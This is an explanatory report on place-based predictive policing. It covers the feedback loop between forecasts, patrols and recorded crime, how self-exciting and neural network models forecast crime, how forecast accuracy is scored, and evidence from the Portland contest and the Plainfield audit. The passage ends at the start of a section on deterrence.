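# Predictive policing with neural crime forecasts: patrols, recorded crime and the feedback between them

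## How a crime forecast becomes a patrol, and a patrol becomes a record

Predictive policing uses statistical models to estimate where crime is likely to happen, or who is likely to take part in it, so that police can act beforehand. In the United States it has mostly dealt with places, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Predictive Policing* (2026). A place-based *crime forecast* estimates how much crime the police will record in each small area during each shift or day. Commanders use these estimates to decide where to send patrol cars. Most of the dispute over the practice arises because officers on patrol write some of the records that the software uses to make its next forecast. Researchers call this cycle from forecast to patrol to record and back a *feedback loop*.

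### One week in an invented district

Millgate is an invented district of nine square kilometres, divided by its police force into 400 squares, each 150 metres on a side. One Monday night, someone breaks in through a back door in Alder Street and steals a laptop. That same night, a man walks down the street with a small bag of cocaine in his jacket. Neither crime is in police records yet.

When a householder finds a broken lock and phones the police, an officer records a burglary with the address and an estimated time. People rarely phone the police about cocaine offences, so few of them enter the record this way.

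That night the forecasting software runs on the past year's records, including the new burglary, and produces an estimate for every square. Many such models raise the estimate near a recent crime for a short while (statisticians call them *self-exciting models*), so the Alder Street square rises from 31st place to sixth. Millgate's commander wants officers to spend their spare time in the top ten squares. On Wednesday evening two officers park in Alder Street. They see no burglar, but the man from Monday comes past, again with cocaine in his jacket, and they stop and search him and find it. One of the officers records a drug offence at Alder Street for that evening, but Monday's offence is never recorded.

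The drug offence's effect on the next forecast depends on which records the software was set up to use. If it uses only burglary records, the offence has no effect. If it uses records of every type of offence, Alder Street now has two recent crimes in the data, one of which was recorded because the forecast sent officers to that street rather than another.

Real systems have worked much like this. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested a self-exciting model with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. In Los Angeles the software used the latest 365 days of records to produce twenty boxes of Millgate's size for each 12-hour shift, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a digest of policing research from George Mason University. The department encouraged officers to "get in the box" when they had time and let them decide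 what to do there.

### What gets into the data

*True crime* means every offence that took place, including Monday's cocaine. Nobody observes all of it. *Recorded crime* is the part that ends up in police data, whoever brought it to notice. An offence that a victim or witness brings to the police, like the burglary, is a *reported incident*. One that officers find themselves, usually on patrol or during a stop, is a *discovered incident*. Both terms come from Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017). Their paper, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, also explains that PredPol, the best-known forecasting product, uses incidents as its input. It therefore predicts where people will report incidents or officers will discover them, which need not be where crime will happen.

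The gap between true and recorded crime is large even for offences with an obvious victim. Americans reported 41% of burglaries and trespasses, 75% of car thefts and 25% of other thefts to the police in 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*. These figures come from a household survey that covers both reported and unreported crimes. Lauritsen and Lopez (2025), in *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, compare that survey with the official police counts and advise readers to consider both. Britain's Office for National Statistics describes residential burglary in England and Wales as well reported and well recorded. That suggests a higher reporting rate than 41%, but the American figure also covers trespassing, and the two are not really comparable.

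Before a phone call becomes a crime record, police have to decide whether an offence took place and which one it was, and the rules for deciding change. Recorded robbery of business property in England and Wales rose by 67% in the year to June 2026. The Office for National Statistics attributes part of the rise to a clarification of the counting rules, under which a thief who threatens a shop worker has committed robbery. A model trained on those records would learn a rise in robbery that came partly from the change in how police recorded it.

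Burglary and drug possession enter police records in very different ways. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) classes theft, which includes burglary, as a victim-based offence, meaning one that a person or business reports. Police closed 69.4% of theft cases without identifying a suspect, so a typical burglary record has a location but no offender. Drug possession has no direct victim, and police may catch the offender at the moment they discover the offence. The record then includes an offender from the start, and it exists because an officer was there.

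The possession count therefore depends heavily on police effort. Suppose that people in the north and south of Millgate carry drugs equally often, and that one search in ten finds some. Fifty searches in the north produce five records, and two hundred in the south produce twenty. On a map of these records, the south looks four times as bad. The burglary count depends much less on police effort, because doubling the patrols doesn't give householders more break-ins to report, though it may make some of them more willing to report one.

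During the first pandemic lockdown, between April and June 2020, theft in England and Wales fell steeply while recorded drug offences rose sharply. Police Professional's *Drug offences rise during lockdown while most other crimes drop* quotes Billy Gazard of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), who attributed the drug figures to proactive police work at a time when other crime was low. Drug use may have changed as well, but victim surveys cannot show whether it did, because the ONS leaves possession out of its household survey since the offence has no specific victim to interview.

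It matters a great deal which records a forecasting tool uses, and descriptions of PredPol differ on this. In the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop, the law professor Andrew Ferguson describes an early tool modelled on earthquake research, evidently PredPol, which used calls for service and the type, time and place of incidents but no arrest data. Ensign and colleagues treat PredPol's input as a mixture of reported incidents and incidents discovered by officers. Both descriptions could be right, because officers can log an incident they discover without arresting anyone.

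### Places, people and hot spots

The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, says predictions can be about places, people, groups or incidents. The Millgate software makes predictions only about places. It holds no names, and it has no data on the man with the cocaine until officers enter his offence, which it stores only as a point on the map.

Person-based systems score individuals. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which began in 2012, scored residents from 0 to 500 on their likelihood of being involved in violence, as shooter or victim. By 2016, more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to draw the department's attention. In Pasco County, Florida, an algorithm flagged likely future offenders, some of them children, and deputies then visited their homes repeatedly, often at night. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, an evidence review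 by the R Street Institute, a think tank, describes both cases. Chicago shut its list down in 2019, and the Pasco sheriff's office agreed in 2024 to end its programme permanently. The practice continues elsewhere. In September 2026, a Techdirt post filed under *predictive policing* relayed a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull drivers over.

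Forecasts about people and forecasts about places raise different objections. A person with a high score can ask what he did to earn it and demand a correction, but people who live in or walk through a ranked square on a map may never learn that it had a rank. European law also treats individual profiling separately. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. The rest of this report covers forecasts about places.

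Ordinary *hot spot* policing is older and simpler. Analysts map where recorded crime has clustered, and commanders send officers to those small areas. They are in effect predicting that next month will look like last year, but nobody computes an estimate for a particular night. One break-in in Alder Street would barely change a map of Millgate's burglaries over the past year, but it moved the square up 25 places in the forecast by the next evening. In their trials, Mohler and colleagues took it as established that concentrating police in stable hot spots reduces crime, and asked whether police could also disrupt hot spots that shift from day to day.

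### The same forecast, different patrols

The *patrol allocation* is the rule that turns a forecast's estimates into officers' time in each area. The forecast doesn't determine this rule, so someone has to choose it.

The estimates for Millgate might add up to ten burglaries for the coming week, with the top ten squares accounting for two of them. If the commander divides patrol time in proportion to the estimates, those squares get a fifth of it. If she uses the same forecast but sends patrols only to the top ten, they get all of it, five times as much. The cut-off also turns small differences in the estimates into big differences in patrol time. If the tenth square has an estimate of 0.16 burglaries and the eleventh 0.15, they get 1.6% and 1.5% of patrol time under the proportional rule, but the eleventh gets none under the top-ten rule.

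Ensign and colleagues take the proportional rule as the proper goal, so an area with a given percentage of the crime should receive that percentage of the police. They reason that if a city had exactly enough officers to stop every crime, this division would do it. By crime they mean true crime, the amount of which the commander does not know. PredPol's users instead sent officers each day to the areas with the highest estimates. A practical reason for doing so is that a force with three cars to spare cannot do much by spreading them over 400 squares.

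Early programmes used forecasts to plan patrols and also changes to the surroundings, such as better lighting or cameras, Ferguson told the National Academies workshop. The choice of response matters as much to the feedback loop as the choice of model. A new street lamp in Alder Street might deter the next burglar, and it adds no discovered incidents to the data.

A decision to patrol a square still leaves open what officers will do there. In a Philadelphia experiment that the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe described at the same workshop, researchers randomly assigned small zones to different treatments. In some zones, officers were only told of the prediction. Others got a marked police car, others got an unmarked one, and a comparison group was policed as usual. An officer sitting in a marked car and an officer searching pedestrians are both patrolling, but they will produce very different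 records.

### From pin maps to PredPol and after

Police have long guessed where trouble would be. Ratcliffe gives the example of a sergeant sending extra officers to parts of town he thought were bad. Maps of past crime made such guesses easier to check. According to the R Street Institute, William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began promoting forecasts in the late 2000s as the next step, and in 2009 the National Institute of Justice funded seven agencies to develop models.

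PredPol grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. Its developers borrowed a model of earthquake aftershocks because they reasoned that a burglary, like a tremor, temporarily makes another one nearby more likely. The first field test followed in Santa Cruz, California, in 2011. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Field Experiments from other disciplines* quotes New Scientist as saying that each day the program flagged ten areas, each 150 metres square, for each of three offences, which were home burglary, theft from cars and theft of cars. The developers founded a company in 2012, and PredPol became the most widely used product of its kind in the United States. By the company's count, 60 US departments had it in 2019, most of them mid-sized.

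Some of PredPol's rivals used different data in their models. Ferguson describes one that added the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events, and another that looked for risky features of the street, such as petrol stations open late at night where people gather and get into fights.

PredPol declined quickly. In 2020 Los Angeles dropped it, and Santa Cruz, the company's home town, banned predictive policing. The company renamed itself Geolitica, and in 2023 SoundThinking, the firm behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, began taking over its engineers, patents and customers. The term "predictive policing" has also gone out of fashion, as several speakers at the National Academies workshop remarked. The forecasts are still in use, but they are now part of larger software packages, where they are harder to pick out. Police outside the United States are buying or building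 similar tools. *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (Ali, November 2026) describes one in use in Dubai.

Researchers have meanwhile turned to neural networks, which learn patterns across places and hours from the data, whereas PredPol used a predefined aftershock formula. Findings about PredPol carry over to neural networks when they depend on the records and the patrols, but much less safely when they depend on that formula.

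### Where people divide

The oldest dispute is over whether the feedback loop occurs in real police data and how strong it gets. Critics argue that old crime data show where police have been and whom they arrested, a view the New Jersey State Policy Lab endorses. Defenders answer that a model trained on burglaries uses reports from victims, whose calls depend little on where police were patrolling.

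Others care more about whether the patrols reduce crime. A police car in the right square might prevent a burglary, or it might only send the burglar to a nearby street, which criminologists call *displacement*. Even if it does prevent the burglary, a car sent using an ordinary hot spot map might have done the same.

The man in Alder Street faces a drug charge because of a burglary forecast, while somebody carrying the same drug through the square ranked 300th walks home. Lawyers use the term *disparate impact* when a rule that mentions no group still falls more heavily on one. People disagree about how far forecast-led patrols have a disparate impact and whether fewer burglaries would justify it. They also disagree about whether engineers can correct the feedback by adjusting the data or police would have to change how they use the forecast.

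## How neural networks forecast crime, and how accurate they are

### Two older methods

A neural network is only worth the trouble if it beats simpler methods, and the simplest in wide use is the *kernel density map*, which is a pin map with the pins blurred. The software takes every burglary from, say, the past year and replaces it with a small bell-shaped hill, highest at the address and lower with distance. Then it adds up the hills:

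score(s) = Σ K(distance from s to burglary i)

Here s is any point on the map, K is the bell curve, and the sum runs over all the burglaries. The analyst must choose the bell's width. A narrow bell turns the map into a set of spikes, and a wide one spreads Alder Street's burglaries over half of Millgate. Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues (2018) write in *Scalable High-Resolution Forecasting of Sparse Spatiotemporal Events with Kernel Methods* that many analysts pick the width by rule of thumb. They also point out that a basic map gives last January's burglary as much weight as last night's.

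The self-exciting model, which PredPol used, takes account of timing. For each square it estimates the rate of crime at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day. μ is the background rate, the level the square would have if nothing had happened there lately. The sum runs over the square's past crimes, with tᵢ the time of crime number i, and each of them adds an aftershock. θ is the number of further crimes that one crime triggers on average, and ω sets how fast the effect fades, with an average delay of 1/ω days.

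Suppose the Alder Street square has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1. A day after Monday's break-in, the rate is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.028, nearly three times the background. After ten days it is 0.017 and after a month 0.011. Nobody can observe which burglaries were aftershocks, so the software estimates, for each burglary, the probability that an earlier one triggered it. It then recalculates μ, θ and ω from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

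In both methods, a person chooses the shape of the curve in advance, whereas a neural network learns the pattern from the data.

### Inside a convolutional LSTM

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the output fits past data. Researchers first built one type, the *convolutional LSTM* (long short-term memory), to forecast rain from radar images. In *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025) adapted it to forecast crime in four American cities and compared the task to predicting the next frame of a video.

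Each frame covers a city for one 12-hour block. The city is divided into cells of 0.2 square kilometres, roughly nine times the area of a Millgate square, and each cell has 39 numbers per frame. One number records whether police data show at least one crime there. Twelve come from mobile phone data. Eleven of these count visits to different kinds of places, such as shops, restaurants and schools, and the twelfth measures how varied the places are. The other 26 numbers come from the census and cover age, income, education, work, marriage and race. The network receives either the last 28 frames (14 days) or the last four (two days), for a window of 16 by 16 cells.

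The "convolutional" part of the network detects spatial patterns. A filter, a block of weights three cells wide and three high, slides across each map. At every position, the network multiplies the nine values under the filter by the nine weights and adds the results. A filter with nine positive weights, for example, gives a high number wherever several neighbouring cells had crimes. Because the same filter covers the whole map, a pattern learned in one district applies in the others. A plain LSTM flattens the map into a long list that doesn't show which cells touch, and in this study it needed about ten times as many weights as the convolutional version.

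Memory across time comes from the LSTM part. The network takes the frames in order and keeps a running memory for each cell. Three *gates*, each a number between 0 and 1, control it. The forget gate sets how much old memory to keep, the input gate how much new information to add, and the output gate how much of the result to pass on. The central step is

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new information

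If the forget gate stayed at 0.9, the trace of a burglary would shrink to 23% of its original size after a week (14 half-day steps), much as the added risk after a crime fades in the self-exciting model. But the network recalculates the gate at each step, so the trace can fade faster in some places than in others.

The network has three of these blocks in a row. A final convolution then gives each cell a number between 0 and 1 for the next half-day. Albors Zumel and colleagues counted any number above 0.5 as a forecast of crime.

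They trained the network with binary cross-entropy, a *loss function*, which is a formula that measures how wrong the output is. If the network gives a cell the number p, the penalty is −log(p) when a crime happens there and −log(1 − p) when none does. The penalty for an output of 0.02 is 3.9 if there is a crime and 0.02 if there isn't. This formula causes trouble when nearly every cell is empty, as in Baltimore, where 98% of cells had no crime in an average half-day, and Los Angeles, where 99.4% had none. A network that gave 0.02 for every cell in Baltimore would have a low average penalty but would never forecast a crime.

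Engineers can work around this in several ways. They can penalize missed crimes more heavily than false alarms, as Albors Zumel and colleagues did for two of the simpler models they used for comparison. They can also change the data. The same researchers sampled windows of the city and kept only those with at least two crimes, so that the network received fewer empty maps.

### Graph networks and attention

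*Harnessing Rich Multi-Modal Data* (Kurihana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a city's irregular districts with a *graph network*, in which each census tract is a point linked to other points. The model first calculates the strength of each link from the distance d between two tracts, as exp(−d²/σ²), which is close to 1 for near neighbours and drops towards 0 further away. It sets links below 0.3 to zero and multiplies the rest by how closely the two tracts correlate on 48 features, such as income, age, race, land use and road density. Convolution then runs along these links, so two adjacent tracts that differ sharply affect each other's forecasts less than two similar ones. Oddly, the model uses only the size of the correlation and ignores its sign, so two nearby tracts with exactly opposite features would also get a strong link.

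One of their networks treats empty areas in a different way. It splits the chance of seeing no crime into two parts:

P(no crime) = π + (1 − π) × ordinary chance of none

With π at 0.9 and a 0.7 ordinary chance of zero crimes, a tract has no crimes 97% of the time. The model can still predict several crimes for the times when any occur.

In a convolutional LSTM, a burglary from nine days ago affects tonight's forecast only through 18 successive updates of the memory. An *attention* layer compares tonight directly with each past frame and computes a weight for each. Albors Zumel and colleagues think attention would capture aftershocks better than their own design, and they give this as their reason for not comparing their network with a self-exciting model. That omission is a fairly large gap in the study, because the self-exciting model is the one police bought.

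### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Accuracy scores for crime forecasts are easy to misread. Suppose Millgate's software flags ten of the 400 squares in each 12-hour shift, which makes 140 alerts a week. Police record ten burglaries that week, each in a different square and shift, and two of them happen in a square flagged for that shift.

| Measure | Definition | Millgate's week |
|---|---|---|
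| Hit rate | crimes in flagged areas ÷ all crimes | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% |
| Recall | flagged cells with a crime ÷ all cells with a crime | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% |
| Precision | correct alerts ÷ all alerts | 2 ÷ 140 = 1.4% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.027 |
| Prediction accuracy index (PAI) | hit rate ÷ share of the area flagged | 20% ÷ 2.5% = 8 |
| Prediction efficiency index (PEI) | crimes caught ÷ the most that any choice of the same area could catch | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 |

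The hit rate is calculated from the number of crimes and recall from the number of cells, so the two are equal here only because no cell had more than one burglary in a shift.

A PAI of 8 means that the flagged squares had eight times as many burglaries as the same area picked at random. Even so, only 2 of the 140 alerts (1.4%) were right. Because there were ten burglaries in total, a perfect forecast with 140 alerts would still have been wrong 130 times.

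Plain accuracy, the share of all squares that the forecast got right, is useless here. The forecast made 146 mistakes (138 false alarms and eight missed burglaries) in 5,600 chances, so it was 97.4% accurate. A program that never forecast a burglary would have been 99.8% accurate.

### Four cities, half a day ahead

Albors Zumel and colleagues used police data from 2019 to 2023 for Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. They trained on the first 90% of the period and tested on the rest. They chose five offences that people are fairly likely to report: burglary, car theft, assault, robbery and homicide. Assault was the most common of these in every city. They compared the network with three other models given the same data: logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs; a random forest, which averages many decision trees; and a plain LSTM.

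For all five offences together, with 14 days of input, the convolutional LSTM's results fell within these limits:

| City | Recorded incidents, 2019–2023 | Cells with no crime in an average half-day | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 132,002 | 97.96% | above 0.65 | below 0.10 | below 0.18 |
| Chicago | 268,627 | 99.03% | 0.65 to 0.76 | below 0.08 | below 0.15 |
| Los Angeles | 438,905 | 99.39% | 0.65 to 0.76 | below 0.08 | below 0.15 |
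| Philadelphia | 265,097 | 98.38% | above 0.65 | below 0.10 | below 0.18 |

The F1 limits can be calculated from the other two columns. The network had the best F1 in all four cities. Logistic regression and the random forest found fewer than 30% of the cells with a crime. The plain LSTM's recall was close to the network's, but its precision was slightly lower.

The network clearly outperformed the other methods, but more than nine in ten of its alerts were false. Baltimore has around 1,050 cells, and about 21 of them have a crime in an average half-day. To find at least 65% of those 21, the network has to flag about 14 of them, and with precision below 10% it flags around 140 cells or more in total. No force can give extra patrols to 140 places every shift. A patrol commander would have to pick the highest-scoring cells, and the published precision and recall don't measure how accurate that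 shorter list would be.

A cell had to score above 0.5 to count as an alert, but fewer than one in ten alerts were right, so the output also can't be a probability in the everyday sense.

The researchers also scored the network more leniently, counting an alert as correct if a crime happened in the flagged cell or any cell touching it. They reasoned that an officer can walk to the middle of a neighbouring cell in five to eight minutes. On this measure, precision rose from 10% to about 50%, but part of that rise comes simply from counting crimes over a larger area. A flagged cell and its eight neighbours cover 1.8 square kilometres, and if crimes in Baltimore fell at random, such a block would contain one about 17% of the time. Because crimes cluster, the real figure for a block in a busy district would be higher. The network does better than chance on this test, but by less than the rise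 in precision suggests.

The published precision may also overstate the network's performance, because the researchers appear to have applied their two-crime rule to the test data as well as the training data. Police can't know in advance which parts of town will be quiet on a given night, so a working system would have to make forecasts for the quiet ones too, where every alert would be a false alarm.

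Separate models for violent crime and property crime did worse than the combined model, and the property crime model did worst because it had the fewest incidents to learn from. Violent crime forecasts mostly improved with the longer 14-day history, while two days of history worked about as well for property crime.

The extra layers helped somewhat. With 14 days of input, the full set of 39 layers gave the best result in 54% of comparisons, and crime history alone did so in 8%. Adding the census layers to the other two kinds of data improved F1 by about 7% in Baltimore, and adding the phone data improved it by about 2%. These are relative gains on a low score. A drawback is that six of the census layers describe the racial make-up of the area, which the self-exciting formula does not use.

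The researchers focus on recall because a missed crime means that no help went where someone needed it. But they write that false alarms are pervasive in every city and could lead to unjustified overpolicing, and they do not offer the results as recommendations for enforcement. They also note that the grid divides the city arbitrarily, that police blur the published locations for privacy, and that the phone data record visits to places but not the routes between them.

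*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) describes an experiment by Vivek and Prathap in which an LSTM was the worst of three methods at predicting crime counts, probably because it had too little training data. The best was ARIMA, a standard statistical model for time series. *Learning A Universal Crime Predictor with Knowledge-guided Hypernetworks* (2025) uses a more elaborate design, in which one network generates weights for another, but it tests its daily forecasts on records from New York in 2014 and 2015 and Chicago in 2016 and 2017. These data are old for a tool meant to forecast current crime. According to *A Fuzzy Logic Framework for Community-Aware Crime Hotspot Detection* (2026), recent reviews of AI crime prediction still list the quality of evaluation as a main concern.

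### The Portland contest

Albors Zumel and colleagues did not include a well-tuned simple map, but an older contest bears on whether one would have done as well as the network. In 2016 the National Institute of Justice offered up to $1.2 million in prizes for forecasts in Portland, Oregon. Contestants received five years of calls for service (requests for police help) and had to submit their maps by the end of February 2017. The institute then scored the maps against the calls made in March, April and May. This test was stricter than those in most research papers because nobody could tune a forecast to calls that had not happened yet.

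Contestants in the National Institute of Justice's crime forecasting challenge could flag at most about half of one percent of the city. The contest had four categories (burglary, street crime, car theft and all calls) and five forecast periods, from one week to three months. *NIJ's Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge* (Hunt, 2018) reports that the institute tested 62 algorithms and that none did well across all categories and periods.

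Mohler and Porter (2017), in *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts*, describe an entry that won nine of the 20 PAI categories in the division for large businesses. Mohler was affiliated with PredPol at the time. Their models were a random forest and a logistic regression, with past events as inputs, weighted less the older they were. They designed the whole system to maximise the PAI, using the smallest cells the rules allowed and rotating the grid over the city until the score peaked.

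Their forecast for car theft in the first week caught three of 71 incidents, with a PAI of 24.9. The smallest area a forecast could cover was about 112 of the smallest cells, so at least 109 of them had no car theft that week. Street crime was much easier to forecast, and one of their models caught 99 of 629 incidents in the first week, with a PAI of 92.8. The difference comes mostly from how tightly each kind of call clusters, so a buyer can infer very little about one offence from the PAI for another.

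Cell size also distorts comparisons. Hunt found that forecasts with smaller cells got higher PAI scores in the contest, but not higher PEI scores. A department's PAI could therefore rise when it switches to a finer grid, even if its policing doesn't improve.

The winning models also give some reason to doubt that burglaries have aftershocks. In Mohler and Porter's logistic regression, past burglaries could affect the burglary forecast through several curves, with average delays ranging from ten days to 1,000 days. The fitted model gave weight only to the slowest of these curves, though recent calls of other kinds did help forecast burglary. Hunt likewise reports that repeat burglaries nearby were less likely than repeats of other crimes. These results don't refute the aftershock idea, because Portland had only about 20 burglary calls a week, which may be too few to reveal a short-lived effect.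 But they do suggest that PredPol-type models forecast burglary in good part by identifying the places that have a lot of it over the years, which an ordinary hot spot map already shows.

Flaxman and colleagues, who also won nine prizes, examined where their advantage came from. Their model combined several kernel density maps from different past periods with a flexible statistical surface. It beat a plain kernel density map, set up by the usual rules of thumb, in 18 of 20 cases, by 0.16 PEI on average. The plain map often failed to find a single correct hot spot for burglary or car theft. But removing the flexible surface from their model lowered its PEI by only 0.05 on average, so most of the gain came from tuning the simple maps properly.

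They also found what looks like a limit on accuracy. For all calls together, the best entries reached a PEI of nearly 0.9 in the first week and 0.97 over longer periods, out of a maximum of 1. For burglary, forecasting over longer periods barely improved any entry's score. Flaxman and colleagues suggest there may be a limit to how well any model can predict rare crimes, though they leave open that more data of other kinds could help. The four-city study used other kinds of data and a much more powerful model, and its precision was still low. But its task was also harder, because it forecast half-days, while the contest's shortest period was a week.

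### Plainfield

Testing a product in use is harder, because a patrol may prevent the crime that the software forecast. Plainfield, New Jersey, unintentionally avoided this problem. It bought Geolitica, formerly called PredPol, but its officials say they never used it to direct patrols.

In The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), journalists compared the software's forecasts with crime reports from 25 February to 18 December 2018. The software issued 80 forecasts a day, 23,760 in all, each for one type of crime in a box about 150 metres wide during one shift of just over 11 hours. Officers had visited 129 of the boxes during the forecast shift. The journalists removed those and drew the remaining boxes slightly too large, to err in the software's favour.

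Fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 forecasts matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1% for burglary.

These percentages, which made the headlines, are less damning than they look because police recorded only 336 crimes of the forecast types in the whole period. Even if exactly one forecast had matched each crime, the success rate would have been just 1.4%. Recall, the share of recorded crimes that the software forecast, is more informative. The software forecast 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, including 20 of 139 robberies and assaults and eight of 116 burglaries.

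Plainfield covers about six square miles, which allows a rough estimate of the PAI. The burglary boxes in force at any moment covered around 3% of the town and contained 7% of burglaries, so the PAI was about 2. The boxes for robbery and assault covered 2% of the town and contained 14% of those crimes, so the PAI was about 7. The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map. That is fair for burglary and a bit harsh for robbery and assault, although with eight and 20 hits neither PAI is precise.

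This does not make the software useful. An officer who visited every burglary box would have found a burglary about once in 1,300 visits. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) quotes the criminologist David Weisburd on the risk of the other visits: "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there." Weisburd had reviewed and approved an early paper by two of PredPol's founders. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, a former customer, wrote that her officers felt they could make similar predictions from experience. When her department complained, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

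Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes and said he loved the results. But a captain there told The Markup he did not know what the sergeant based this on, and the 129 visits in ten months look more like chance than organised patrols. Including the visited boxes made no significant difference to the results of the analysis.

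### Measured against the records

All of these scores compare forecasts with recorded crime or calls to the police, not with the crime that actually occurred. A forecast can therefore score better by reproducing a gap in the records.

Suppose the north and south of Millgate each have ten burglaries in a month, but victims report only eight in the north and four in the south. If forecasts are scored against reported burglaries, a model that forecasts eight and four gets a perfect score, while one that correctly forecasts ten in each area is marked down for both, especially the south.

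Patrols can also raise a forecast's accuracy score by discovering crimes. If officers go to a flagged square and find a man with cocaine, the alert counts as correct for software that forecasts all offences, even though the patrol it prompted led to the discovery. If a patrol car deters a burglary instead, the alert counts as a false alarm. Once police act on a forecast, its score therefore reflects both the prediction and the effects of the patrols, and nobody can separate them without knowing where officers went. Of the 38 jurisdictions whose forecasts The Markup had obtained, only Plainfield supplied enough data on this.

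Researchers can limit the problem by choosing which offences to forecast. Albors Zumel and colleagues left out drug crimes because those depend on policing decisions. In *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024) built an estimate of unreported crime into the network, which made its forecasts fairer but less accurate.

Crime category labels need checking because they can be misleading. In the Portland contest, the National Institute of Justice's "theft of auto" category included calls about recovered vehicles, so part of the task was to forecast where stolen cars would be found. "Burglary" included calls about prowlers, and "street crime" included drugs and prostitution.

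### Which police systems are neural networks

PredPol was not a neural network, and neither were the two contest winners described above. SoundThinking, which took over Geolitica's customers, told The Markup that it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime prediction code. It had acquired a rival product, HunchLab, in 2018. The type of model behind its current patrol software is unclear.

Two other systems used by police, the Dutch Crime Anticipation System and the American product CivicScape, may have been neural networks, but this has not been confirmed. The word "AI" in a press report or brochure isn't enough evidence, because vendors also use it for random forests and regressions.

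The neural networks with published accuracy scores are research models tested on past crime records. Mohler and colleagues' field trials used a self-exciting model, so they cannot show how well a police force would do if a neural network chose which map squares to patrol.

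## The case for sending patrols where crime is forecast

Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist, and George Mohler, a mathematician, helped develop PredPol's aftershock model and co-founded the company. They defend forecasts of this kind directly. The criminologists Lawrence Sherman and Jerry Ratcliffe are better known for experiments on hot spots, but their work supports much of the same argument. Governments have also adopted the argument, most ambitiously in Britain. The full case has six premises, and not every supporter would accept all of them.

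### 1. Crime clusters in a few places

In 1989 Sherman and colleagues reported that about 3.3% of addresses in Minneapolis produced over half of the city's calls to the police, as *Filaments of crime* (2019) recounts. In *The law of crime concentration and the criminology of place* (2015), David Weisburd argued that the share of places that accounts for a given share of crime will be nearly the same in every city if researchers use the same measure of crime and the same small unit of area. He called this the *law of crime concentration*. His unit was the street segment, meaning both sides of a street between two junctions. Across eight cities, the worst 1% of segments had about a quarter of the crime and the worst 5% had half.

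Weisburd and Zastrow (2021), in *Crime Hot Spots*, counted recorded crime on New York's 83,547 street segments in 2010, 2015 and 2020. In each year, between 1.27% and 1.38% of segments accounted for a quarter of recorded street crime, and between 5.5% and 5.8% accounted for half. These shares barely changed even though recorded crime fell by almost a fifth over the decade. In 2020, the median segment in the group that accounted for a quarter of the crime still had 55 crime reports, about one a week, while more than 40% of the city's segments had none.

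Some of this clustering would appear even if crimes were scattered at random. New York has about 300 homicides a year, so even if no two happened on the same street, a tiny fraction of its streets would account for all of them. Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020) use this example in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration* to explain why the usual figures are too high. They compared real crimes in New York, Chicago and Philadelphia with randomly scattered ones. Most types of crime did cluster, but less than earlier studies had reported, and least in the neighbourhoods with the most crime.

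For all offences together, though, chance can't explain the pattern. New York averaged about four crimes per street segment in 2020, and scattering them at random would have left only about 2% of segments without any.

Some offences cluster more than others. *Spatial concentration and temporal regularities in crime* (2019) covers 25 cities, in most of which the share of places with x crimes falls off roughly as

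p(x) ∝ x^(−α)

A higher α means that extreme hot spots are rarer. For theft, α is between 2.1 and 3.0, so places with ten times as many thefts are about 125 to 1,000 times rarer. For burglary, α is between 2.9 and 6.0, so places with ten times as many burglaries are at least about 800 times rarer. This is a problem for supporters because burglary is the offence they most like to forecast.

### 2. The clusters are partly predictable

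Crime clusters help a commander only if past ones show where the next crimes will be. Many do, because they stay in nearly the same places. Nearly all of New York's hot spots in 2010 were also hot spots in 2020, according to Weisburd and Zastrow. Crime also varies by season, in patterns that differ by offence (*Inequality, Crime and Public Health*, 2022).

Stable hot spots do not need daily forecasts, so the case for making forecasts daily depends mostly on *near-repeat victimisation*, the tendency for a burglary to be followed within a few weeks by others close by. One proposed mechanism is a *boost*, in which the break-in itself raises the risk of another nearby. For example, a burglar who breaks into one house may learn that the back doors on the street have weak locks and that nobody overlooks the alley. The house next door probably has the same floor plan. He has reason to return soon,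 before the residents fit better locks, or he may tell a friend.

The rival explanation is a *flag*. Alder Street was always an easy target, and the break-in merely made that visible. Timing helps to separate the two. If the street's risk is constant, a second burglary is no likelier in the week after the first than in a week six months later, whereas a boost should produce a bunch of burglaries soon after the first. (A burst of burglaries each December would produce bunches too, so researchers have to allow for the season.)

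Brantingham and Mohler's model allows for both, though the burglary calls in the Portland contest suggest that the boost may sometimes be small.

### 3. Visible police deter

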